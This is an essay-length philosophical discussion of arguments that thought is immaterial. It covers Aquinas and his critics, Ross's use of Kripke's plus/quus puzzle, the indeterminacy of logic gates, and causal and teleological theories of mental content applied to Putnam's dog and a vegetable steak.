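In a debate with Klima published by the Society for Medieval Logic and Metaphysics (2001), Pasnau points out that even a soul that subsists might have nothing to do after death. Aquinas believes that a soul without a body acquires a new way of thinking that doesn't need phantasms. To prove that the soul is immortal, Aquinas would have to prove that this happens, and Pasnau doesn't see how he could.

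### Klima's two ranges

In the same debate, Klima tried to state the argument from the tongue precisely. Call the range of natures that the intellect can represent R′. It includes being a stone, being a cow and being an electron, and nothing can have two of these natures at once. Call the range of states by which the intellect represents them R. Being in one state from R excludes being in another. The argument then runs:

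1. Something that represents every nature in R′ by taking on different states from R cannot have any of those states permanently, by its own nature. Otherwise it would always represent the same thing.
2. The intellect can represent every material nature.
3. So the intellect has none of the states in R by its own nature.
4. If R is the same range as R′, the intellect has no material nature, so it is immaterial.
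5. If R is a different range, the intellect can have some state that is not a material nature. That state is immaterial, and so is the intellect.

Klima illustrates the first step with heat-sensitive film, which records the temperatures of bodies by changing colour. Permanently discoloured film can't record anything. The film also has a temperature of its own, but Klima accepts that this doesn't stop it from recording the temperatures of other bodies. It must lack a fixed colour, though, because it uses colour to represent temperature. The example of the tongue hides this distinction, because the bitter coating is both something the tongue could taste and what stops it from tasting anything else.

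Pasnau accepted the argument up to the last step. He agreed that R can't be the same as R′, since nobody thinks about a stone by having a stone's nature in the mind. But he said a state that isn't a material nature may still be a feature of something material. For example, a mind could work like black-and-white film and represent each nature by its own pattern of greys. Pasnau doubted that any mind works like this, but Klima had given no reason why one couldn't.

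Klima replied that we can understand patterns of grey too, so R′ must include them. If a brain has only finitely many such patterns, and each represents just one thing, then representing the patterns themselves would leave none to represent stones. This argument assumes that every concept needs a separate state, which is also the weak point of a similar argument by James Ross.

Klima's other reply uses a version of Bertrand Russell's paradox. A concept of all and only those concepts that do not represent themselves would represent itself if and only if it didn't. Klima concludes that this concept must lie outside the range of material forms. But an immaterial concept defined the same way would lead to the same contradiction. The paradox is a reason to doubt that every description we can put together gives us a concept of exactly the things described. Pasnau's objection to the last step therefore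 stands.

### Iron, goggles and a pink retina

Ordinary instruments also count against the principle that a thing cannot detect what it has in its own nature. A compass needle is made of steel, which is mostly iron, and it swings towards a lump of iron held beside it partly because of its own iron. An iron ship is more like the feverish tongue, because the hull pulls the needle away from north, but navigators can measure the error and correct for it.

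A skier in lightly tinted amber goggles can make a similar correction. The snow looks yellowish, but she knows it is white, and she can still tell a red flag from a blue one. If the lenses let through only red light, a red flag and a white one would look alike, and knowing about the lenses wouldn't help her tell them apart. So interference prevents knowledge when it erases differences, but not when it shifts everything in a regular way. The patient's tongue erases differences, since honey and vinegar both taste bitter to him. Aquinas would have to show that the brain's own nature would likewise erase the difference between thinking of stones and thinking of dogs, and neither the tongue nor the vase example gives us a reason to think so.

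Magee (1999), in *Aristotle and Aquinas on Immateriality of Intellect*, reports Thomas Russman's related objection that a material intellect should be able to receive the forms of all material things, just as a pink retina can receive green. Augros points out that the retina does contain a reddish-purple pigment, without which light would pass straight through and we would see nothing. He thinks the retina still obeys Aquinas's rule, because it has to receive photons and has none beforehand. But a physicalist can say the same about the brain, which lacks the pattern of activity required for thinking about stones until someone thinks about them. If the rule requires only this, a bodily organ can satisfy it.

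### The proper objects of the intellect

Norman Kretzmann, a historian of medieval philosophy, and Pasnau both objected to the argument of article 2. Pasnau asked why a mind made of grey matter should be able to think only of grey matter. He saw no reason to link what a thing physically is with what it represents. Defenders of Aquinas reply that these critics misunderstand what he means by proper objects. A power's proper object is what it grasps first and directly, such as colour for sight and sound for hearing. An ear can be pink without any loss of hearing, because colour is not the proper object of hearing. The proper objects of the intellect are the natures of bodies, so a bodily intellect would contain one of its own proper objects.

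Augros gives the fullest version of this reply. He considers the objection that the part of the brain responsible for sight has a colour but doesn't see it, so we must know things by having a likeness of them, not by physically having their features. Augros answers that, for Aquinas, a likeness is necessary only when the thing itself can't be in the knower. The mind needs a likeness of a stone because the stone can't be in it, but an angel needs no likeness of itself because it is already present to itself. If the intellect were a part of the brain, that part's nature would also be present to it. The intellect would always be thinking about that part of the brain, and could never think about anything else on its own. Augros says sight is different because it does not consist in being a certain colour, and because the brain is not the part of the visual system that receives colours from outside.

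This reply shows that Aquinas did not simply forget the difference between having a nature and representing it. But it depends on the claim that a power knows any proper object present in it, and its examples are God and the angels. Aquinas holds that they are intelligible because they have no matter, and that forms in matter are not yet intelligible. This suggests that a bodily intellect would know nothing about itself. Augros notices this and answers that if the idea of a bodily intellect leads to both results, it must be impossible. A physicalist can reject the principles behind both. Aristotle, for example, thought that the brain's job was to cool the blood, so if he was thinking with his brain, its presence did not give him knowledge of it.

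Augros's discussion of touch also weakens his case. A hand always has some temperature, and he accepts that this affects which of two bowls of water feels warmer. Yet people can still tell hot water from cold. An organ that already has one of the proper objects of its sense can therefore perceive the others, if imperfectly. To rule out a bodily intellect, Aquinas needs the stronger claim that such an intellect could not know other bodily natures at all.

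### Ross's counting argument

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argues from the range of the intellect without relying on the idea that a nature gets in the way. He does so in a footnote, separately from his main argument about the definiteness of thought. Christopher Cherniak had argued that a physical object cannot be in infinitely many states, so a mind that is a computer made of brain has only limited understanding. Ross supposes that such a brain could have 10^140 different thoughts, one for each of its possible states. Arithmetic has infinitely many theorems, so infinitely many of them would have no brain state available, and we could not even understand them. Ross thinks that we can understand any theorem, and he concludes that the brain is not the organ of thought in the way that the eye is the organ of sight.

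About 465 on-off switches have 10^140 combined settings, and a human brain has some 86 billion nerve cells, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. But citing a bigger number wouldn't answer Ross, because any finite number falls short of infinity.

A better reply is that not every thought needs its own state. There are more than 10^140 whole numbers with 141 digits, yet a child who knows the ten digits can read any of them aloud, digit by digit. The child doesn't need a separate state for each number, only a few states that can follow one another in any order. Similarly, a limited vocabulary and a few rules of grammar can produce endlessly many sentences. This also answers Klima's worry that a brain would run out of patterns. We can think of a grey square beside a black one by combining concepts we already have, without reserving a state for that arrangement.

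Finite rules can cover infinitely many cases, but this reply doesn't establish that a finite brain could take in every one. A brain of fixed size, working without paper, can distinguish only finitely many numbers, however it combines its states. A child reading out a million digits, for example, will forget the first ones long before the end.

People probably couldn't do so either. Someone who read ten symbols a second for eighty years without sleeping would get through about 25 billion symbols. Only finitely many theorems are that short, and nobody could live long enough to read any of the others. Ross knows that we can't work through infinitely many theorems one after another. He calls our infinite capacity "selective", meaning that no theorem is closed to us because of its subject matter, and he sets aside accidents of presentation and intelligence. But if we may imagine a person with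 unlimited time and memory, a physicalist may imagine a brain with unlimited time and paper. Most theorems are beyond both the person and the brain unless we drop the limits, and once we do, counting theorems no longer gives any reason to think that the person could understand one that the brain could not.

A Thomist could answer that a brain is limited by what it is, whereas the intellect is limited only because it depends on bodily images. This is consistent with what Aquinas says about phantasms. But no one has observed a human intellect without those limits, and everything people have ever understood is finite. The best evidence for an unlimited capacity is that we grasp rules, such as the rule for addition, that determine the answer even for numbers too long to write down. Whether a brain could grasp such a rule depends on what it takes to follow one rule rather than another, and the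 number of states a brain has does not settle that.

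## Ross on the adding machine and definite thought

Someone who learned addition at school can work out 68 + 57 without having seen that sum before. They will answer 125 and be sure that this answer fits what they have always meant by "plus". Saul Kripke asked in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) what makes them right about that. Ten years later, Ross used Kripke's puzzle to argue that adding cannot be a wholly physical process.

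### Plus and quus

Kripke invented an operation that he called "quus". For any two whole numbers x and y:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, in every other case

So 52 quus 3 is 55, the same as 52 plus 3. But 68 plus 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5. Suppose a person has only added numbers below 57. All their answers so far are correct by either rule. Kripke imagines a sceptic who tells this person that they have always meant quus by "plus", and that if they want to go on as before, they should answer 5 when asked for 68 plus 57.

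Nobody would believe the sceptic, but it is hard to find a fact that proves him wrong. The person may remember thinking "I mean plus, not quus", but the sceptic will ask what they meant by "plus" when they thought it. They may say that adding is putting two heaps together and counting the result. The sceptic will reply that by "count" they perhaps meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5.

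Most people have added numbers larger than 57, but the sceptic can choose a higher cut-off, because nobody has added numbers of every size. Ross describes an operation that agrees with addition for 10^40 years and then gives answers that are one too high. No machine would last long enough to reveal the difference. Even an endless list of answers might not distinguish two operations, because they can agree on all the even numbers and differ on the odd ones. Only a list of every possible sum would exclude every rival to addition, and no machine can do both the sums it does and all those it might have done instead.

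Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by "plus", not just that we cannot find out. According to Kripke, even God, knowing everything about a person's past behaviour and sensations, could not tell whether they had meant plus or quus.

### Ross's argument

Ross thinks that the sceptic would be right if people were only physical things. Since people do add, he concludes that they are something more. Peter Dillard, one of his critics, and Feser, who defends him, both set out the argument in three lines:

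1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring and reasoning by a rule of logic. It is determinate if it has one definite form and no other incompatible form, so that a person is adding and not quadding. Whether earlier events determine later ones is a separate question. Ross's main argument requires only that some thinking is determinate, though he believes that all of it is. He allows that thinking may need a physical medium, as speech does, and denies only that it is wholly physical.

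Ross insists that a thought has its form on each single occasion. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. This holds even if they never add again, and even if they slip and write 23, because adding badly is different from guessing. The same goes for modus ponens, the rule "if p then q; p; therefore q". Someone who reasons this way uses a form that never leads from truths to a falsehood, whatever p and q may be. For Ross, the form is more than the list of inputs and outputs, which he compares to the tail of a comet.

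By this standard no machine adds, because everything a machine does also fits some operation other than addition. Kripke's sceptic concluded from this that nothing settles which operation a machine performs. Ross concludes that it performs none of them, since anything that really adds must be adding and not quadding. He writes that "the machine adds the way puppets walk," meaning that it produces the right answers by a different process.

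A physicalist could reply that people don't really add either, but only do something close to it, just as a carpenter makes something close to a rectangle. Ross thinks the consequences of this reply are enormous. If nobody ever reasons by a valid rule, then neither does the physicalist, whose own argument loses its force. The physicalist must also say what people fail to do. That requires defining addition, and anyone who defines addition is already thinking about that one operation and no other. Feser adds that philosophers such as W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett, who deny that thought has definite content, do so in the name of natural science, which depends on mathematics.

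All this is a strong reason to believe that people add, but no reason to believe that brains don't. A physicalist can accept that people add and conclude that a physical fact that Kripke's sceptic has missed makes this true. The argument then depends on how strong the case is that no physical fact could make it true.

### What the circuits would do

A list of past answers leaves out most of the physical facts about a calculator. An engineer who opens the case can work out what it would display for 68 + 57, even if nobody has ever pressed those keys. A calculator built to compute quus would need a part that compares each number with 57, and she can see that this one has no such part.

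Something similar is true of a person who adds on paper. The column method needs a table of only 200 entries, which covers the hundred pairs of digits, each with and without a carried 1. A child can learn the whole table and add longer numbers by using it more times. If brain scans one day showed how the child stores the table, they might also show that there was no extra step for numbers above 57. So the fact that a person's answers to date fit both rules does not prove that their brain fits both equally well.

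The sceptic can still ask about sums that are too long for any brain or calculator, where the machine would just stop. He can also say that the calculator is a quus machine that malfunctions whenever it displays 125. Kripke thought this second reply was important because whether an answer is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, and that was the original question. We can't tell by examining the machine, though we can ask the programmer.

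In *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, Ramos-Díaz (2026) defends this reasoning with a very simple machine, a wire, which is an example from the computer scientist Edward Stabler. If three pulses of voltage go in at one end, three come out at the other, so Stabler said that the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. But suppose the wire can carry at most ten pulses, and nothing comes out when more go in. Ramos-Díaz defines a rival function, "quidentity", which returns numbers up to the wire's limit unchanged and returns 0 for larger ones. People used to identity would call the wire a very limited device, while people on another planet who were used to quidentity would call it an excellent one.

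Stabler had said that the wire would compute identity if it kept working normally for long enough. Ramos-Díaz replies, as the philosopher Jeff Buechner did earlier, that this assumes what Stabler needs to prove. If the wire is a quidentity device, then going silent after ten pulses is normal for it, and an eleventh pulse would be a fault.

This seems right about the wire, because it makes no difference to a wire whether the eleventh pulse gets through. Living things are a harder case for Ramos-Díaz. A heart that stops pumping has failed, even though nobody designed it or needs to interpret it. Ramos-Díaz extends the argument to organisms because they are finite too, but finitude doesn't explain why a brain could not have its own standard of failure, as a heart does.

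Feser is in a particularly awkward position because, as an Aristotelian, he believes that natural things have built-in ends. He uses this point to distinguish them from computers, whose functions come from outside. If hearts are for pumping, one purpose of brains might be to get sums right. Dillard raised a similar objection using a match, which tends to produce flame and heat rather than frost. Feser answered that a form in matter only approximates the ideal form that the intellect abstracts from it, so the match's powers are not fully determinate.

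That answer works better for shapes than for sums. A drawn circle is only roughly circular, but a calculator that displays 125 is not displaying roughly 125. Ross said in 1992 that the indeterminacy he meant was different from the gap between real bodies and the idealised laws of physics, though Feser points out that Ross brought idealisation into the argument in a later book.

Feser could give a better answer, that a natural end may be real but too coarse to separate addition from all its rivals. An animal that quadded with a cut-off of a trillion would live as long and have as many young as one that added. Feser makes a similar point about whether a dog's brain has any state that stands for meat in particular. So biological ends could explain why a brain that answers 5 to 68 + 57 has gone wrong, but they seem unable to explain what makes an answer wrong when the sum never mattered to anyone.

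### A gate with two meanings

Dillard had offered a different counterexample in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011). Computers consist largely of logic gates, small circuits that combine signals. An AND gate outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are true, and an OR gate outputs "true" when at least one of them is. Dillard said that the difference between the two is physical and determinate. Feser replied that whether a circuit is an AND gate or a faulty gate of another kind depends on what its designer intended.

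The example has a simpler problem, which arises even when nothing is faulty. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf describe a gate that works with two voltage ranges, low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) and high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). Its output is high only if both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading with high as "true" | Reading with low as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
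| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The fourth column defines AND, and the fifth defines OR. Nothing about the voltages makes either one the correct reading, so Dillard chose a poor example.

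The swap does not affect every gate. A NOT gate turns high into low and low into high, so it is still a NOT gate if the two labels change places. Fresco and colleagues point out that the same is true of any circuit made entirely of such gates. They advise neuroscientists to look at what neighbouring cells do with the output of a group of nerve cells before saying which function the group computes. They do not infer that thinking is immaterial.

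The two readings may be compatible. If each input is high when a certain door is shut, the output is high when both doors are shut and low when at least one is open. The gate then combines the doors' being shut by AND and their being open by OR, and both descriptions are true at once. An isolated gate, however, has no connection to doors or to anything else its voltages might stand for.

### The surroundings

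Brian Leftow makes a suggestion of this kind in a chapter of Koons and Bealer's collection *The Waning of Materialism* (2010). He begins with Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the history of a rabbit", and Quine thought that no fact about the speaker's behaviour would decide between them. Leftow, who is sympathetic to Aquinas, suggests that this may be a reason to agree with Aquinas that the brain is not the organ of thought. But he adds that it would not follow that thought is immaterial, because information missing from the brain might be present in the brain together with its physical surroundings.

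Feser answers that Quine had already taken the surroundings into account, since the linguist can see both the speaker and the rabbit. He also extends Kripke's point about malfunction. Even if we treat a person and the whole physical universe as one machine, we can still ask whether the next thing the person says is a correct sum or a fault in a machine that quadds.

The surroundings help with the gate, because the wires run to doors and not to windows. They help much less with plus and quus, because if the cut-off for quus is high enough, a thinker could meet the same objects whether they meant plus or quus. So Leftow's suggestion can help a physicalist explain thoughts about rabbits or doors, but the physicalist needs something else to explain arithmetic.

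Feser also relies on John Searle's view that a machine computes only relative to the people who use it, and not by virtue of its physics alone. Philosophers of computing disagree about this. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, agrees that computation depends on an observer ascribing it to a physical system and is not intrinsic to that system. White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, thinks Searle has noticed only that whether an explanation holds can depend on how we describe the thing explained, which is also true of many explanations that nobody would call relative to an observer.

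### Is addition more natural than quus?

Quus seems artificial because it changes arbitrarily at 57, which suggests another reply to Ross. In 1983 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that a word or thought has the most natural of the meanings that fit the way people use it. Green is more natural than "grue", a word that Nelson Goodman made up for things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. On this view, people mean addition by "plus", because quus fits their usage no better and is less natural. Addition has some claim to be natural, since the lengths of two rods laid end to end add up at 57 centimetres just as they do at 5.

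Ross agrees that there are definite structures in nature, such as benzene rings and carbon crystals. But he denies that they are examples of pure functions, because a description of a benzene ring has to mention the kind of atoms it is made of, whereas addition applies to anything that can be counted.

In *Ross revisited*, Dillard (2014) asked why a process could not be definite in the same way. His example is mitosis, in which a cell divides and each new nucleus gets an exact copy of the chromosomes. He defines "schmitosis" as a process identical to mitosis for some very large number of divisions, after which it produces entirely different chromosomes. Every observed division fits both descriptions. But nobody infers that cells don't really undergo mitosis, or that something immaterial must be guiding them.

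Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, grants this for the sake of argument but replies that mitosis is not a parallel case, because it has no meaning. Feser says Ross was asking whether anything physical could have a definite meaning, not whether physical processes belong to definite kinds.

The reply is fair, but it concedes more than Feser acknowledges. Ross's examples of 10^40 years and of curves through a finite set of points were meant to show that *any* physical process is indefinite, because a rival description always fits it equally well. If cells definitely undergo mitosis although schmitosis fits the record, then a rival description is not enough to make a process indefinite. The argument therefore has to rest on something peculiar to meaning. Ramos-Díaz suggests that this is correctness, since what a machine tends to do is different from what is correct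 under the rule.

Lewis's proposal was also meant to help explain correctness. If a person means the most natural candidate, that candidate is also the standard for judging their mistakes, including a tendency to forget to carry the 1. A Thomist may fairly object that naturalness can only favor one candidate over another, and cannot explain why a brain state means anything in the first place. A physicalist would need a separate theory for that. Naturalness alone also can't determine which candidate a person means, because people who have read Kripke can think about quus too. Presumably they mean quus by "quus" because they compare each number with 57 before they answer, which no one does when adding.

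So Ross and his defenders have not shown that nothing physical could determine whether a brain or calculator computes plus or quus. Its wiring can rule out a cut-off at 57, and naturalness might rule out other cut-offs. But many physicalists find the idea of naturalness obscure, and those who reject it still have to explain what rules out functions that differ from plus only for very long sums.

### Kripke's sceptical solution

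Dillard also thought that a physicalist could give up the claim that thought is determinate. Kripke had found in Wittgenstein what he called a "sceptical solution" to the puzzle. It concedes that no fact about a person makes it true that they mean plus, and instead describes when other people are entitled to say that they do. A teacher may say that a pupil means addition by "plus" once the pupil's answers agree often enough with those the rest of the community would give. Quine similarly held that we may take someone to mean what we mean as long as their remarks don't produce blank stares or rolled eyes.

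Feser can easily deal with the blank stares. Students find it very odd to hear someone infer that the sky is blue from "Either the sky is blue or 2 + 2 = 5" and "2 + 2 is not 5", but the argument is valid. Many of them will nod at "If it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; therefore it is raining", which is invalid because a burst pipe would also wet the streets. A nod also needs interpreting as much as a word does. Searle similarly complained that if nothing settles whether I mean plus or quus, nothing settles whether I mean agreement or "quagreement".

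In *Ross revisited*, Dillard answers that whether one sentence follows from others in a formal language has nothing to do with human thinking, so there can be valid arguments even if no thought is determinate. Feser replies that this misses the problem because, although there may well be valid arguments, there is no fact about whether anyone has ever used one if Dillard is right about thought.

These objections succeed against the claim that our thoughts have no definite meaning at all, but are less successful against the more moderate claim that our thoughts are only as definite as we ever need them to be. Suppose nothing about us settles whether we mean "if" or a rival word that works differently only in sentences more than a trillion words long. Every argument anyone has ever given would be equally good on both readings, including the argument for the moderate claim.

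Ross would object that reasoning is valid only if its form never leads from truths to a falsehood, and that the rival form might do so in one of the enormous sentences. But people who never meet such sentences can be completely reliable in the cases they deal with, even though their thoughts are not completely definite. The moderate claim does conflict with mathematicians' belief that they have exactly one operation in mind when they talk about the sum of any two numbers, however large. But unlike a total denial, it is not obviously self-defeating.

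### A sign that is only a sign

If nothing in a brain can make a thought a thought of plus, calling the thought immaterial doesn't yet explain what does. An immaterial act of thinking, like a brain state, lasts for a short time in one person's life and still has to cover infinitely many sums.

Thomists answer with an existing distinction between two sorts of sign. John of St Thomas, a seventeenth-century follower of Aquinas, drew the distinction, and Feser takes it from a modern logic textbook by Francis Parker and Henry Veatch. A material sign is also a thing in its own right. Smoke is a sign of fire, and a striped pole is a sign of a barber's shop, but a chemist could describe the smoke completely without mentioning fire. Words are material signs too, since they have a sound and a shape, and might have meant something else or nothing. A concept, by contrast, is a formal sign, which has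 no nature apart from its meaning. We cannot ask what the concept of addition happens to mean, because there is nothing to it besides its being the concept of addition.

The sceptic's question depends on a gap between a sign and its meaning. He takes something the person said, did or pictured and interprets it differently. A formal sign has no such gap, so he has nothing to reinterpret. Parker and Veatch also argue that formal signs must exist, because we learn what one word means from other words, as in a dictionary, and this would go on for ever unless some signs had their meaning without help from others.

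Kripke considered the idea that meaning plus is a basic kind of state, unlike any sensation or tendency to behave. He granted that it might be irrefutable but called it "desperate", because it left the state "completely mysterious". He asked how a finite state in a finite mind could rule out a quus-like interpretation. Feser replies that Kripke assumes we can understand meaning only by reducing it to something else. Even if the state is mysterious, Feser would rather accept it than say that nobody ever means anything, which he considers incoherent.

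Feser is right that a basic state is not absurd just because it is basic. But the Thomist answer doesn't explain how a person comes to mean plus. It is the claim that some concepts have a fixed meaning and that one of them means addition. It is also doubtful that a concept could be only a sign. If Socrates' and Plato's concepts of a stone are distinct, as Aquinas holds, each must have something besides its meaning that makes it Socrates' or Plato's. John of St Thomas could answer that belonging to Socrates is not part of what the concept presents to him. But a physicalist can say the same about the chemistry of a brain state. Socrates doesn't need to examine and interpret his nerve cells to think about stones, any more than he needs to examine his soul.

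The argument from dictionaries is compatible with this physicalist answer. It shows that some signs must have their meaning without anyone looking it up, but not that these signs have no other features. If a brain state gets its meaning from the way the brain uses it, nobody has to look up the meaning, and the explanation stops there.

Learning raises a further difficulty for the Thomist. A teacher can give a child only a finite number of examples, all of which fit countless rivals to addition, yet children grasp addition. If the intellect abstracts what the examples have in common, as Thomists will say, it would still have to favour plus over quus, because the examples fit both. The most likely reason it would do so is that plus is more natural. A Thomist who says this relies on the same idea as Lewis, and will find it harder to object when a physicalist uses it.

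Dillard worried instead that if behaviour does not settle what someone means, we can't know what anyone else means, or even what we ourselves meant yesterday. Feser answers that we remember our past thoughts as well as our past behaviour, and that everyone has to explain how we know other minds. His reply seems adequate, since a physicalist who thinks meaning is a hidden fact about the brain has the same problem.

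### Whether machines add

Ross's followers do not quite agree about whether calculators add. The physicist Robert Oerter, who debated the argument with Feser, quotes him in Oerter (2013), *What Does Ross Say?*, as saying that Ross does not deny that a pocket calculator really adds, only that its physical properties are enough to make this so. But Ross wrote that "the machine never adds", and gave the further reason that machines handle numerals whereas people add numbers. Feser's version is easier to believe, because it lets us say that a calculator adds in the sense that people made it and use it for adding. Ross's further reason is weak, since a person doing a long sum on paper also writes numerals.

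Computers now do much more than add, and have proved theorems that no mathematician had proved before. Ross's argument applies to them just as it does to a pocket calculator. He imagines a device that fetches each answer in a sealed envelope and hands it over unopened. Its answers could match those of addition perfectly although it never added anything, so for Ross no output could prove that a machine reasons. This protects his argument from anything computers may go on to do, but it also weakens his appeal to the success of mathematics. Ross had said that really adding and really reasoning by valid rules are essential to the reliability of our thinking, and he challenged anyone who denied that we do so to explain that success. He also conceded that machines may get the right results more reliably than we do. If a machine can find a correct new proof without one determinate thought, then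 determinate thought is not necessary for finding proofs, and the success of human mathematicians is no longer good evidence that they have it. Ross could still say that a string of symbols is a proof only for someone who understands it, but that would not explain the reliability of the machine, or perhaps much of our own.

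## The dog's idea of meat and physical accounts of concepts

In *Does Evolution Explain Representation?*, a chapter of *Renewing Philosophy* (1992), Hilary Putnam imagines a dog that happily eats a steak made of vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes exactly like beef. He asks whether the dog has made a mistake. The dog was wrong about the steak if the relevant state of its brain means "meat", but right if that state means "stuff that looks, smells and tastes like this".

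Putnam thinks the question makes no sense. A person who found out about the vegetable protein would take back the thought that they had eaten meat. Putnam's eldest child was distinguishing "real" things from "make-believe" ones at about two and a half. But a dog probably cannot think that meat comes from an animal, so nothing in the dog favours one meaning over the other. A rubber steak will disappoint the dog at the first bite, but the dog can never discover that a satisfying dinner rested on a false belief. Putnam calls the dog's state a "proto-concept" and says that its reference is indeterminate.

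A Thomist can accept all of this, since Feser also denies that dogs have concepts. This is more awkward for a physicalist, who thinks a human concept is a brain state too, because something physical must then give the human state the definite meaning that the dog's may lack. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan developed three of the best-known theories of what this could be. They all tried to explain meaning without relying on anything that already involves meaning, such as a person's intentions.

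### Why causes are not enough

The simplest theory is that a brain state means whatever causes it. Both meat and the vegetable steak cause the dog's state, so on this theory the state means "meat or vegetable steak". The dog could then never be wrong, because anything that fooled it would become part of what the state meant.

Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's word for an "or" statement. It arises even when the dog makes no mistake. The rattle of a bowl may set off the dog's state although the dog doesn't take the rattle for meat. Meat also affects the brain only through a smell and the activity of nerves in the nose, and the simple theory gives no reason to say that the state represents the meat rather than the smell or the nerve activity.

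### Dretske on what a state is for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Dretske's theory, which starts from natural signs. An event R indicates a condition C if, in the circumstances, the probability of C given R is 1. Where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels set them off, a ringing bell no longer indicates that someone is there.

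Indication leaves no room for error, because a doorbell that rings when nobody is at the door does not indicate that anybody is there. Dretske therefore proposed that a state means what it has the *function* of indicating, since a thing can fail to perform its function, as a diseased heart fails to pump.

A state can acquire such a function through learning. Suppose a puppy has a brain state that occurs only when meat is near. Approaching the meat brings a reward, and the state gradually comes to control the puppy's approach. The state gained this control because it indicated meat, so its function is now to indicate meat. If a vegetable steak triggers the state years later, the state fails to perform its function and the dog is mistaken.

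But a state that occurred only near meat also occurred only near a meaty smell. If its function is to indicate the smell, the dog is right about the vegetable steak. Dretske saw the same difficulty in certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that guide them down to the oxygen-free mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them draws them upward, which kills them. They seem to be mistaken about where the mud is, but the magnets' only function may be to indicate magnetic north, and they still do that.

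His solution was to require that the animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing. A dog may learn that the crackle of butcher's paper means dinner, and later that the sound of the fridge door does too. No fixed list of smells and sounds then matches the state, and what the signs have in common is meat. Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is complete at that point.

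The perfect substitute raises a further problem, because new signs can indicate it as well as they indicate beef. If the probability of meat given the state was 1 during the puppy's training, then so was the probability of "meat or a perfect substitute", since adding an alternative can't make a condition less likely. The state therefore indicated both conditions. Dretske would have to say that learning used only one of them, but the reward was a good taste and a full stomach, which the substitute would also have provided.

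Fodor also made this point by imagining that the puppy met the substitute on the last day of its training. The state would have occurred then too, so it is arbitrary to say that the puppy learned "meat" and not the longer alternative. A trainer may have wanted it to learn only "meat", but Dretske can't appeal to that, because wanting something already involves meaning.

### Fodor on right and wrong uses

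In *A Theory of Reference*, the next chapter of his book, Putnam explains Fodor's own theory with the word "cat". Pictures of cats make people say "cat", but only because cats do. If cats stopped having this effect, probably because the word had changed its meaning, the pictures would stop having it too. The reverse is not true, since people who couldn't recognise pictures could still say "cat" when they saw one. Fodor proposed that mistakes depend on correct uses in this one-sided way. On his theory, a state means X if:

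1. it is a law that Xs cause the state;
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and Xs do not depend on it in return;
3. this dependence holds now, and is not just a matter of history.

Fodor uses "law" to mean a generalisation with exceptions, like those of geology. The third condition deals with Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because food had once made them salivate. Salivating is not a thought about food. Since the bell later makes the dogs salivate even without food, the dependence is only in the past and does not count.

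The theory explains the rubber steak well. Rubber triggers the dog's state only because meat does, and a dog that learned to ignore rubber would still respond to meat. The vegetable steak is harder to explain because the dog can't tell it from beef, so any change that stopped the dog from responding to one would stop it from responding to the other. Each response depends on the other, so the second condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the same problem with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people called jade before chemists could distinguish them.

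On Fodor's theory, the dog's state cannot mean meat, but it might mean the smell of meat. If meat began to smell of soap, the old smell would still trigger the state, but if the smell stopped triggering it, meat would too. Meat's effect therefore depends on the smell's effect, and not the reverse, which favours the smell as the meaning. The dog's state would then be accurate whenever its dinner had that smell. But dogs also recognise meat by sight. The look and the smell trigger the state independently of each other, so perhaps nothing meets Fodor's conditions and the state has no meaning.

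The theory works better for people than for dogs, because someone who reads the label will stop thinking "meat" about the substitute but keep thinking it about beef. Even so, Putnam argues that the theory fails for the word "soldier". Both impostors and real soldiers make people say "soldier". If impostors stopped doing so, the most likely explanation would be that the word had changed its meaning, and then real soldiers wouldn't make people say it either.

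It is also unclear why one thing's ability to produce a brain state should depend on another's in the way Fodor describes. A surgeon's electrode could produce the brain state for "dog" in someone whether or not dogs could. The obvious reason that foxes produce it only because dogs do is that people mistake foxes for dogs. But this assumes that the state already means "dog", which is what Fodor wanted the dependence to explain.

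### Millikan on the users of a state

Millikan looks at what uses a state instead of what causes it. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), illustrates her idea with monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey calls and others respond. The call's meaning depends on the circumstances in which their response helps them survive. Similarly, inside a single animal, one part of the brain can produce a state and another can use it.

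Millikan's usual example is the frog, which flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The frog's feeding system exists because the things it caught in the past were food often enough. Millikan concludes that the brain state that triggers the tongue means "frog food", although the frog's eyes cannot detect nourishment. Unlike Dretske, she does not require the state to have been reliable, only right often enough to keep frogs fed.

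On this theory, what the dog's state means depends on what the chewing and digesting of past dogs needed in order to keep them alive. They needed something nourishing, whether or not it came from an animal, so the state means something like "food here". The dog is right about the vegetable steak if the steak nourishes dogs as well as beef does. If the steak tastes perfect but has no food value, the dog is wrong and may never find out. Whether the dog is right doesn't depend on where the steak came from or how it tastes, the two things Putnam mentioned.

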